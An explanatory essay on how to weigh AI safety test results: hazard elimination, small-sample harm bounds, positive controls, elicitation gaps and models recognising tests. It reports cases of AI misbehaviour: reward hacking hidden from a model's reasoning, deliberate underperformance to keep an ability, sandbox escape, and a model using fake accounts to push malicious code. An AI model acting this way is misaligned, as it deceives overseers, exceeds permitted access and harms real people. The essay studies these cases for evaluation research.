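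Suppose a second team has the same model and the same test results, but started with only 3% for unlisted failures and 62% for safety. After both eliminations, its confidence in safety is 62/65, or 95%, so it can release the model. The two teams disagree only about how likely unlisted failures are, which neither has tested. The experiments with pruned fault trees showed that people tend to set this probability too low when they can't see the missing causes, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the red team's report.

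Search-and-rescue planners have a formal procedure for the same difficulty. As Hill (2012) explains in *Cognition in the woods*, they divide a search area into segments, give each one a probability of containing the lost person, and reserve some probability for the "rest of the world" outside the area. When searchers find nothing in a segment, the planners update these probabilities with the formula for an imperfect test, whose sensitivity they call the probability of detection. Nobody searches the rest of the world, so its probability grows with every failed search, but if it started out unrealistically low, it takes a long time to become noticeable. In earlier work, Hill found that the most common reason for not finding someone in reasonable time was that the person had left the search area and the planners had extended it too late.

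Hill gave 32 trained planners a map and a story about a missing deer hunter. At first they put an average probability of 17% on the "rest of the world", the catch-all for anywhere outside the search area. One group then considered five ways the hunter could have walked out of the area, and its average rose from 19% to 22%. The other group considered the five segments inside the area, and its average fell from 16% to 14%. These shifts were small, and nobody can say which group ended up closer to the truth, because the hunter was fictional. But the first group, which had just put the chance of his leaving at about 19%, gave the five exits a total of 72% when it considered them one by one. Experienced people can give very different estimates for the same catch-all depending on how someone asks, which is a reason to be wary of any release decision based on such an estimate.

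### Looking for the cause of a known fault

Because the lost hunter is certainly somewhere, clearing one part of the woods makes every other place more likely, and no number of empty segments can show that nobody is lost. Falk and colleagues give a similar example from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each empty bust he smashes raises the chance that the pearl is in any given remaining bust, until the last is certain to hold it. He never has to consider that there may be no pearl, because he has given that possibility a probability of zero.

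Investigations after an accident often take this form, as at Tyler, where the clinic resumed treatment once a test had ruled out an electrical fault. Suppose the staff had assumed that the machine injured the first patient, and had thought an electrical fault 50% likely, a software error 20% and something else 30%. (These figures are invented.) Ruling out the electrical fault raises the probability of a software error to 40% and of something else to 60%. The probability that the machine is safe stays at zero, because dividing zero by the remaining 50% gives zero. The test was useful for deciding where to look next, but it gave no reason to switch the machine back on.

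Staff in that position are rarely certain that the machine was responsible. If they had been only 90% sure, the chance that the machine was safe would have started at 10%. Ruling out the electrical fault would have raised it to 18%, which is a real improvement but still far too low to treat anyone.

Ruling out a fault is also different from repairing one. Suppose the Tyler engineers had replaced all the electrical parts without first checking whether they were faulty. If the replacement worked, it would have made the machine safe provided that an electrical fault had been the cause, which on these figures had a probability of 50%. A repair improves safety only to the extent that the repaired part was likely to be the cause, so AECL's redesign of the microswitches after Hamilton probably improved it little.

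The same difference applies when no fault is known. If the pathogen developer retrains its model so that A is gone whether or not it was there to begin with, the 25 models with A join the safe ones, and the probability of safety becomes 75%. If the developer instead discovers that A is absent, the probability is 67%. A successful repair therefore raises confidence more than finding that A is absent. But the guarantee that the probability of safety cannot go down applies only when the system stays the same, and retraining may introduce a new failure.

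### Results that count against one failure and in favour of another

In practice reviewers don't learn "A is absent". They see a test result, and the result may bear on several failures at once.

Suppose evaluators think a model is 60% likely to be safe, 20% likely to break rules openly to finish its work (A), and 20% likely to do the same but recognise tests and behave well during them (B). They give it a long series of awkward tasks, and it completes them all without breaking a rule. A safe model might still make a few harmless slips over so many tasks, so we assume it would break no rules only 20% of the time, compared with 1% for a model of type A and 90% for one of type B.

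| | Before | Chance of a spotless record | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.40 |
| A: breaks rules openly | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| B: behaves well in tests | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.60 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.302. The reviewers have nearly ruled out A, whose probability is now below 1%, but the probability that the model is safe has fallen from 60% to about 40%. It fell because the result they saw is much more likely under B than if the model is safe. If an infallible source had told them only that A was absent, they would have been right to raise the probability of safety to 75%.

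A result raises the probability of safety only if a safe system is more likely to produce it than an unsafe one. Here the two kinds of unsafe model are equally common, and on average they produce a spotless record 45.5% of the time, compared with 20% for a safe model. If safe models also produced one 90% of the time, the same result would have raised the probability of safety to 75%. So the argument depends on how often a safe system would produce a spotless record. Reviewers seldom know this, but they can find out by running the same tasks on systems they have independent reasons to trust.

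People do not usually ask this question unprompted. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) review evidence in *Selective hypothesis testing* that people tend to check one hypothesis at a time and accept it once the support seems sufficient. They consider this an efficient habit that often leads to satisfactory judgements. The habit goes wrong when the evidence, such as a spotless record, also supports a rival hypothesis.

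Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe something like this in a Google training run, where a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score from the automatic grader without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) gives the measurements. Over the course of training, words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who read only the reasoning might have reported that the problem was mostly solved.

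These are different measures, so they combine only roughly. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed about level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not produce a released model. The reasoning was still useful, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end. But the penalty had made reasoning that didn't mention hacking much weaker evidence of honest work, and a reviewer who did not know about the penalty would have drawn too strong a conclusion from the 61%.

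### When one elimination bears on other hazards

So far each model has had at most one failure, but real models can have several. The formula for safety still holds, because it depends only on the fact that a safe model lacks A. However, the effect on B can change.

Suppose A and B each have a probability of 31%, and the reviewers rule out A for certain.

- If a model can have only one of the two, B rises to 45% (31 out of the remaining 69).
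- If the two are unrelated, B stays at 31%.
- If they share a cause, B falls. Say there is a 30% chance that training has taught the model to exploit its graders. With that habit, it has an 80% chance of showing A and separately an 80% chance of showing B, and without it the chance of each is 10%. The absence of A cuts the probability of the habit from 30% to 9%, and this brings B down to 16%.

Someone who argues that a good result on one hazard is evidence about another should therefore be able to name a shared cause and give some evidence that it produces both failures. Such evidence exists for some kinds of misbehaviour. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a model trained on examples of fairly harmless reward hacking went on to hack in ways that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. If mild and serious cheating often arise together like this,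 the absence of mild cheating is some evidence against the serious kind.

This inference works only if the reviewers found A absent in a model that nobody had specifically trained to avoid it. If the developer trained against A as a precaution, without checking whether it was there, its absence is not evidence about the habit, and in the example the probability of B stays at 31%. If the developer saw A and then trained it away, the sighting raises the probability of the habit from 30% to 77% and that of B from 31% to 64%. Both stay at those higher levels if the training removed only A and left the habit in place. Developers train hardest against the hazards they test for, so many of the clean results in a release document will be less informative for this reason.

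Public test results offer a rough check on how closely hazards correlate. The front page of Gray Swan's tracker has results for three recent models on chemical misuse, biological misuse and cheating on ordinary tasks.

| Model | Chemical attack succeeds | Biological attack succeeds | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
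| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The models come in the same order in every column. If the order in each column were random, all three columns would match only one time in 36, so this is a hint that models that do well on one hazard tend to do well on others. A developer's general care with safety training may affect results on all of them. This is only a hint because OpenAI made two of the three models and released them in the same family, and because the chemical and biological tests use the same kinds of attack. The tracker has misuse results for 54 models and cheating results for 20, which would allow a much better comparison.

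Even if models ranked in the same order on every risk, knowing the size of one risk would not be enough to work out the size of the others. Gemini 4 Neon is about twice as easy to break as GPT-6.2 Astra on biological weapons and about four times as easy on chemical weapons, but it cheats ten times as often. A buyer who knew only the biological figures could guess correctly which model cheats more, but not how much more.

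### Murder mysteries and what people do after an elimination

Psychologists have studied how people revise their beliefs when one possibility is ruled out, mostly with detective stories. In 1985, Robinson and Hastie gave people short murder mysteries and had them rate, as the clues came in, how likely each suspect was to be guilty. *Tracing the footsteps of Sherlock Holmes* (Van Wallendael and Hastie, 1990) summarises the finding that people usually changed only the rating of the suspect the clue was about. Even when a clue cleared a suspect completely, they often left the other ratings unchanged. If exactly one suspect is guilty, this is a mistake, because the cleared suspect's share of the probability must be redistributed among the others.

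The participants may have understood this but been bad at putting numbers on it, so Van Wallendael and Hastie measured how much evidence people asked for. In their first experiment, 40 students read "The Murdered Banker", with three or four suspects, and requested clues one at a time until they were reasonably certain who did it. Half of them received a news flash at the start that gave one suspect an airtight alibi. Someone who sees that clearing one suspect incriminates the rest should need fewer clues about the others. The students who got the alibi asked for 2.37 clues per remaining suspect, compared with 1.99 for the other students, a difference small enough to be chance.

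The ratings after ordinary clues showed the same pattern. Students changed at least one rating after 189 clues, and in almost half of those cases they raised or lowered some suspects' ratings without moving any others in the opposite direction. If they had followed the rules of probability, each change in the rating of the suspect named by a clue would have come with an equal and opposite combined change in the other ratings, giving a correlation of −1. The actual correlations ranged from about −0.06 to −0.42.

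A second experiment, with 120 students and five suspects, varied the timing of the alibi. An alibi after ten clues should help more than one after five, because people have firmer suspicions to redistribute by then. Students used an average of 13.2 clues with the early alibi and 12.4 with the late one, which was again not a reliable difference. A third experiment, also with 120 students, fixed the number of clues at 15 and included some that named several suspects at once, to encourage students to think of the suspects as a group. This made no difference to how often they changed one rating without adjusting the others.

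Van Wallendael and Hastie conclude that people probably treat each suspect as a separate question. They admit that the evidence is "hardly conclusive", because this theory predicts no effect in any of the three experiments and they found none. They also suggest another explanation, that people may have noticed that the alibi made the case easier and used the advantage to become more certain before answering. In the second experiment, 70% of those with the early alibi named the right culprit, against 26% of those who finished without ever seeing one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the people who never saw an alibi were those who had stopped early, but it leaves the second explanation open.

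When the procedure forces people to redistribute an excluded option's probability, they often give it only to similar options. Zhao and Osherson (2013), in *Category-based updating*, showed 41 students a rapid series of 100 coloured shapes and asked for the probability that each of eight shapes would be the next one drawn. They then ruled out one of the eight and asked again. The computer accepted only answers that added up to 1. When the excluded shape belonged to the group the student thought more likely (the blue ones, for example), students tended to give its probability to the other blue shapes and leave the green ones unchanged. Their answers were closer to this pattern than to the correct calculation in 91 of 131 trials, and in 57 of them the total for the likelier group did not change. When the excluded shape came from the less likely group, 78 of 124 answers were closer to the correct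 calculation. A second experiment, with 30 students and questions such as which of eight cities was the largest, gave similar results.

A safety reviewer who reasoned like this might keep "unsafe" at a fixed 50% and, on ruling out pathogen help, raise malicious software to 20% and unlisted failures to 30%. That is correct when a fault is known to exist, but when a fault is merely possible, it means the elimination adds no confidence in safety. A reviewer who crossed out A and left every other figure alone would gain no confidence either. Both habits undervalue an elimination, which is the opposite of the Yakima staff's mistake.

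These experiments are weak evidence about safety reviews. The participants were students who spent less than an hour on problems with nothing at stake. Only one suspect could be guilty, whereas a model can easily have two failures, so a reviewer who rules out failure A is right not to change their estimate of an unrelated failure B. Van Wallendael and Hastie similarly point out that people outside the laboratory seldom have a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities, and that treating each one separately may be a sensible default.

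How people learn about the possibilities seems to matter too. McKenzie (1998), in *Taking Into Account the Strength of an Alternative Hypothesis*, taught people to recognise two invented illnesses. Those who learned to tell the illnesses apart tended to treat a symptom of one as evidence against the other. Those who learned about each illness separately, by comparing patients who had it with patients who didn't, tended to ignore or underweight the alternative. They considered it more when asked about their confidence in a different way. A developer that has one team for biological risks and another for deception teaches its reviewers the second way. They may be slow to notice when a result that clears the model of one failure is also what the other failure would produce.

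The biggest gap is that every mystery had a murderer. The students knew that somebody had killed the banker, so none of them could clear one suspect and conclude that the banker had died of natural causes.

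## Judging a red-team or benchmark result that found nothing

In the pathogen example, the reviewers assumed the red team's test would find the failure in 60% of the models that had it. Release documents rarely give such a figure. They usually give the number of attempts and harmful answers, such as 2,000 and zero, and the reader has to judge from these how easily the test could have missed a failure.

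### How many attempts it takes

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of requests of a certain kind, and testers send it *n* independent requests of that kind. The chance that all the answers are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 520 requests, a model that fails one time in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful answers, but a model that fails one time in 1,000 has a 59% chance.

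To turn a clean run into an upper limit on the harm rate, we can ask how high the rate would have to be for such a run to be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 520 requests this gives 0.57%, or one in 174. The limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. This shortcut is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983. It gives 0.58% for 520 requests and 0.15% for the pathogen developer's 2,000.

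The limit means that a model with a harm rate of 0.57% or more would have had a clean run at most one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the harm rate is below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on which rates were plausible before the test. A rate below the limit can still be serious. A model that fails 0.5% of the time would give about 5,000 harmful answers to a million such requests.

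AdvBench, a widely used public collection, contains 520 harmful requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research arm of the security company APIsec, Kaur (2026) calculates how often a model would pass tests of various sizes without giving a harmful answer.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
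| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Most public test suites have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. A clean run on one is good evidence against a common failure but almost no evidence against a rare one, and most catastrophic failures are rare.

### The evidential ceiling

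To update on a clean run, a reviewer needs its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the failure is present divided by its probability if the failure is absent. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio well below 1 strongly favours safety. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds on a given testing budget. A benchmark reaches its ceiling in the direction of safety when the model gives no harmful answers, and summarising or regrouping the results later cannot raise that ceiling.

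Kaur compares a model with an unacceptable harm rate to one with half that rate, since a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. Suppose the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. After 520 harmless answers, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, so a reviewer who thought the two models equally likely should lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to 44%. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to 7%. The next table gives the number of harmless answers a developer would need.

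| Aim | Worse rate is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worse rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How large a cut is enough depends on what a wrong release would cost. Whatever the answer, there is a harm rate below which the developer cannot afford enough prompts. If *N* is the largest affordable number, *r* is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the unacceptable one, and τ is the likelihood ratio that the developer wants to reach, the boundary is at about

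*p* = −ln τ / (*N*(1 − *r*)).

With 100,000 prompts and the modest aim of halving the odds, this comes to a failure rate of about 1 in 72,000. For failures rarer than that, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and use other kinds of evidence. The paper does not claim that any particular kind of weapons misuse is that rare, because nobody has measured those rates well.

The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and it looks low for a developer that can write prompts and grade answers automatically. Ten million prompts would move the boundary to about 1 in 7 million, although it would be hard to make that many prompts that really differ. A stricter grader can also help. Counting answers that contain part of a dangerous procedure, as well as complete ones, makes the event more common, so a smaller test can detect it. The developer then has to show that partial answers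 are a good guide to complete ones.

### One failure against a clean run

Kaur also asks when a clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The likelihood ratios below, converted from the paper's figures, are for 520 prompts. Ratios above 1 favour the worse model.

| Worse of the two harm rates | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
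| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

The two results carry equal weight when the worse rate is about 1 in 750, and for more common failures the clean run is the stronger evidence. Kaur offers this as a reply to people who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The reply is fair but less striking than it sounds. When the worse rate is 1 in 100, both results favour the safer model, because the worse model would give about five harmful answers on average and the better one two or three. The clean run outweighs a failure that favours the less safe model only when the worse rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

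All this applies to claims about how often a model does something. One usable protocol that testers can reproduce disproves a developer's claim that a model *cannot* help make a pathogen, and Kaur accepts that no number of harmless answers can offset it.

The same paper examines eight public test suites. If one model's harm rate is 1 in 100 and another's is half that, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 14.9% with XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% with SafetyBench (2,100 prompts), and is 22.6% with AdvBench. An 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate takes fewer prompts than comparing two models. With 299 prompts, a model that fails 1 time in 100 has at most a 5% chance of passing without a failure, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. None has the 2,995 prompts needed to do the same for a failure rate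 of 1 in 1,000.

This audit is about the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them, and the suites do not all test for harm. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. Kaur admits that the mathematics is old, but the tables are useful because a developer can consult them before running a test.

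### Testing for the absence of several capabilities

The same arithmetic applies to a model's capabilities. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the question as a formal test. The developer chooses a threshold success rate, runs trials and counts how often the model succeeds at the dangerous task. The developer may conclude that the model's success rate is below the threshold only if so few successes would be very unlikely for a model at the threshold. For a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% risk of error, this takes 299 trials with no successes or 473 with one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them.

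They also propose a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each trial and stops once there is enough. It needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. A developer can't get the same reduction by stopping an ordinary test when the results look good, because that increases the chance of a wrong verdict.

A release document usually covers many capabilities, so there are many chances to be wrong. Suppose a model has 20 dangerous capabilities, all exactly at the threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the one it measures. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one capability is wrongly cleared. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Here that allows each test a 0.25% error, which raises the number of trials it needs for a 1% threshold from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi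 also give a correction based on the work of statistician R. J. Simes, which is often less strict than Bonferroni's and never stricter.

The developer needs to correct for multiple tests if a release document gives 20 separate verdicts and readers may rely on any one of them. If the document claims only that all 20 capabilities are below the threshold, the uncorrected tests are enough, because a model with even one capability above it would pass all 20 tests at most 5% of the time. In either case, a correction does not account for capabilities that nobody tested.

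### When the attempts are not separate

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce prompts by rewording a small number of templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the next. In the extreme case, every version of a template gets the same response, so 2,000 prompts written from 20 templates amount to 20 attempts. The upper limit on the harm rate then rises from 0.15% to 14%.

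Most cases are less extreme. For prompts that come in groups of size *m*, a standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how closely responses within a group agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57% to nearly 2%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary limit alongside one from a statistical model that includes the grouping.

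An early example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as one attempt, Kaur puts the rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were bad. According to the card, one of the four prompts produced bad behaviour about half the time. Users would want to know the rate per response, which nobody can work out from those figures.

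Red-team campaigns raise the same problem. Suppose an expert spends a day sending a model 100 messages, each based on the last answer. Kaur counts the day as one attempt because the messages depend on one another. A second attempt would need a different expert who didn't know what the first one had tried. A developer who reported 100 failed attacks would be exaggerating the sample size a hundredfold, and Kaur thinks this is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

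Attempts also stop being independent when a developer fixes the model between them. Suppose the red team finds six successful prompts, the developer trains the model to refuse them, and the team reruns the same 2,000 prompts. If none succeeds, that shows the training worked on those six. To learn whether it worked on others, the team needs prompts that weren't used in the training.

### Whether the test would have found the failure

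A good red-team campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts, even though it counts as one attempt. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and appears to succeed against 10% of acceptable ones, perhaps because the graders sometimes mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. Matching that ratio with AdvBench-style prompts would take about 4,400 harmless answers when the worse harm rate is 1 in 1,000. Two such failed campaigns bring the ratio down to 0.01.

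Now suppose another campaign also succeeds against 90% of dangerous models, but succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones. Its failure gives a ratio of 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. Even five failures in a row are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the better campaign. So attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer, does not by itself show how good a test is.

To learn how often a test catches a dangerous model, testers need a positive control, a system they know has the failure. The pathogen developer could take a version of its model that biologists have confirmed can give usable help, and have separate groups of testers run the whole procedure on it 20 times. If 12 of the runs find the failure, the test's sensitivity is about 60%, though with only 20 runs the 95% confidence interval is 36% to 81%.

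A control model with its safety training removed will answer anyone who asks, so it can show that the questions are sensible and the graders can recognise a dangerous answer, but not that the testers can get past a refusal. To show that, they need a control that refuses ordinary requests but gives way to a known attack. Kaur observes that AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their tests catch those models. At Tyler, the AECL engineer who tried to reproduce Malfunction 54 was testing a machine known to have the fault, which made it a positive control. His failure showed that his way of typing could not find the fault.

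Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search whose sensitivity can be roughly estimated. In July 2026 the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real system. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An initial filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as bad.

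Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time, so four controls are too few to rule out a sensitivity that low. All four incidents also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of set-up mistake. The search could be very good at finding incidents like those and much worse at finding others.

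Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, took a similar precaution when it built an automated monitor for cheating in its tests. It ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many the monitor missed. The institute still presents its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

### How hard the testers tried

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because the testers did not draw that ability out. Testers draw out abilities, a process called elicitation, by writing better prompts, supplying tools, allowing repeated attempts or training the model further. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that tests set a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a success shows that the model can do at least that much. Developers know that their precautions must go beyond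 this bound, but they do not know how far.

Several results from 2024 and 2025 show how large the gap can be. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects them in a critique of how AI companies explain their test results. The most dramatic example involves Meta's tests of hacking ability. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, repeated the tests with better elicitation, giving the models tools such as a debugger and allowing many attempts. The score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. If so, Meta reached the right conclusion, but its tests had not established it.

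A model's score on Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Allowing several attempts is often realistic, because a user can try again and keep the best answer. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten attempts, reasoning that someone could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without great effort.

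In a third case, Anthropic tested two of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR, an independent evaluator, had earlier got a score of 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. If the scores are comparable, changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman suspects this was because Anthropic's elicitation was weaker than METR's.

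Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because there was too little public information for a systematic study. They show that a weak attempt can miss a lot, but not how often that happens or how well the same companies test now. A reader can still ask what tools, how many attempts and how much time the testers allowed. In 2024, the American and British government institutes called their joint findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet "preliminary" because they had worked with limited time and resources. *Limitations*, a section of an AI safety textbook that quotes them, adds that even the format of the examples in a prompt can change a model's performance enormously.

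Elicitation can also improve after release, as users find better ways to work with a model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous should show a large margin of safety. A model that fails even the easy steps of a dangerous task, with good tools and many attempts, is more reassuring than one that narrowly fails the last step. Clymer and colleagues also expect this argument to weaken over time, because a model that can do half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

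### Whether the test resembles real use

A large, sensitive test can still use the wrong tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that evaluators can't check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they check something easier, such as whether the model helps a person pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. The substitute can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post argued that the tests at the time did not require long memory or learning on the job, so a model could do well on them and still be little use to a real attacker.

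The requests may also differ from real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. On a measure of similarity in wording, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and 0.06 with the real questions. This is unsurprising, because most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. A model that fails only when people write to it in Welsh will pass every test in English, so a clean run can't be used to set an upper limit on harm in use unless there is reason to think that the test requests resemble real ones.

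A further difficulty is that recent models often recognise tests. *Limitations* reports that some models deliberately did badly at arithmetic after learning that a high score would lead their developers to remove the ability. Kaur notes that a positive control overstates a test's sensitivity if the model under test behaves differently when it suspects a test.

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026, is a current example. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach, and tested whether Mythos 5.2 would stay inside it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic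 rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Only a few organisations have access to Mythos 5.2, but the result matters more widely because Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same underlying model.

The test was probably Siren, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. It gives a model a routine task and leaves something outside the sandbox that would help finish it. Recent Claude models left the sandbox in roughly 20% to 33% of these scenarios, though they misbehaved afterwards much less often than older ones. If these are the same tests, 3.1% is how often the model used what it found outside, and a reader who took it for the rate of leaving the sandbox would underestimate that rate by a factor of six or more.

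The older model's 39% makes the 3.1% more informative. Mythos 5 is close to a positive control, because it has misbehaved outside a simulation. In 2026, UK AISI gave it a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. It took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes it using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The sandbox test often caught Mythos 5, so the test can detect at least one model with a real problem of this general kind.

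This applies to Mythos 5.2 only if the newer model treats the test as its predecessor did. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a separate test of a pre-release version, in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

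Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 scenarios but raises the possibility of a test in 960 of them. An evaluator who trusted only the other 40 could rule out misbehaviour rates above about 7%, instead of above 0.3%. The 7% is probably too high, since a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it, but it may be too low if the model suspected a test in some of the 40 without mentioning it. The 96% comes from UK AISI's test, so it can't be used to correct Anthropic's 3.1%.

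A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it thinks someone is judging it, or worse because it thinks nothing around it is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. When Anthropic ran Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 through a simulated copy of another Mythos 5 incident, the models did harmful things less often, though still at rates the company found concerning, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they know they are being tested.

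Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believed nothing was real. That seems right, because the model could make the same mistake in use, as Mythos 5 did. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is still reason to think Mythos 5.2 is less inclined than Mythos 5 to exploit a weak sandbox, but 3.1% is not a good estimate of how often it would do so in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

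### What each result permits a developer to say

Kaur proposes a form that developers would complete for each hazard and each model. They would record the threat, the procedure, what counts as one attempt, the exact numbers of attempts and failures, the number of responses per prompt, and how much results agree across related prompts. They would also record how often the procedure succeeds against a positive control and against an acceptable model, the likelihood ratio, and how much the test requests differ from real ones. Developers already have many of these figures, but in nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and attempts.

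The wording of a claim can then follow from what the testers did.

| What the testers did | What they can write |
|---|---|
| Sent 520 independent prompts and got no harmful answers | "On prompts like these, the harm rate is below 0.57%, at 95% confidence." |
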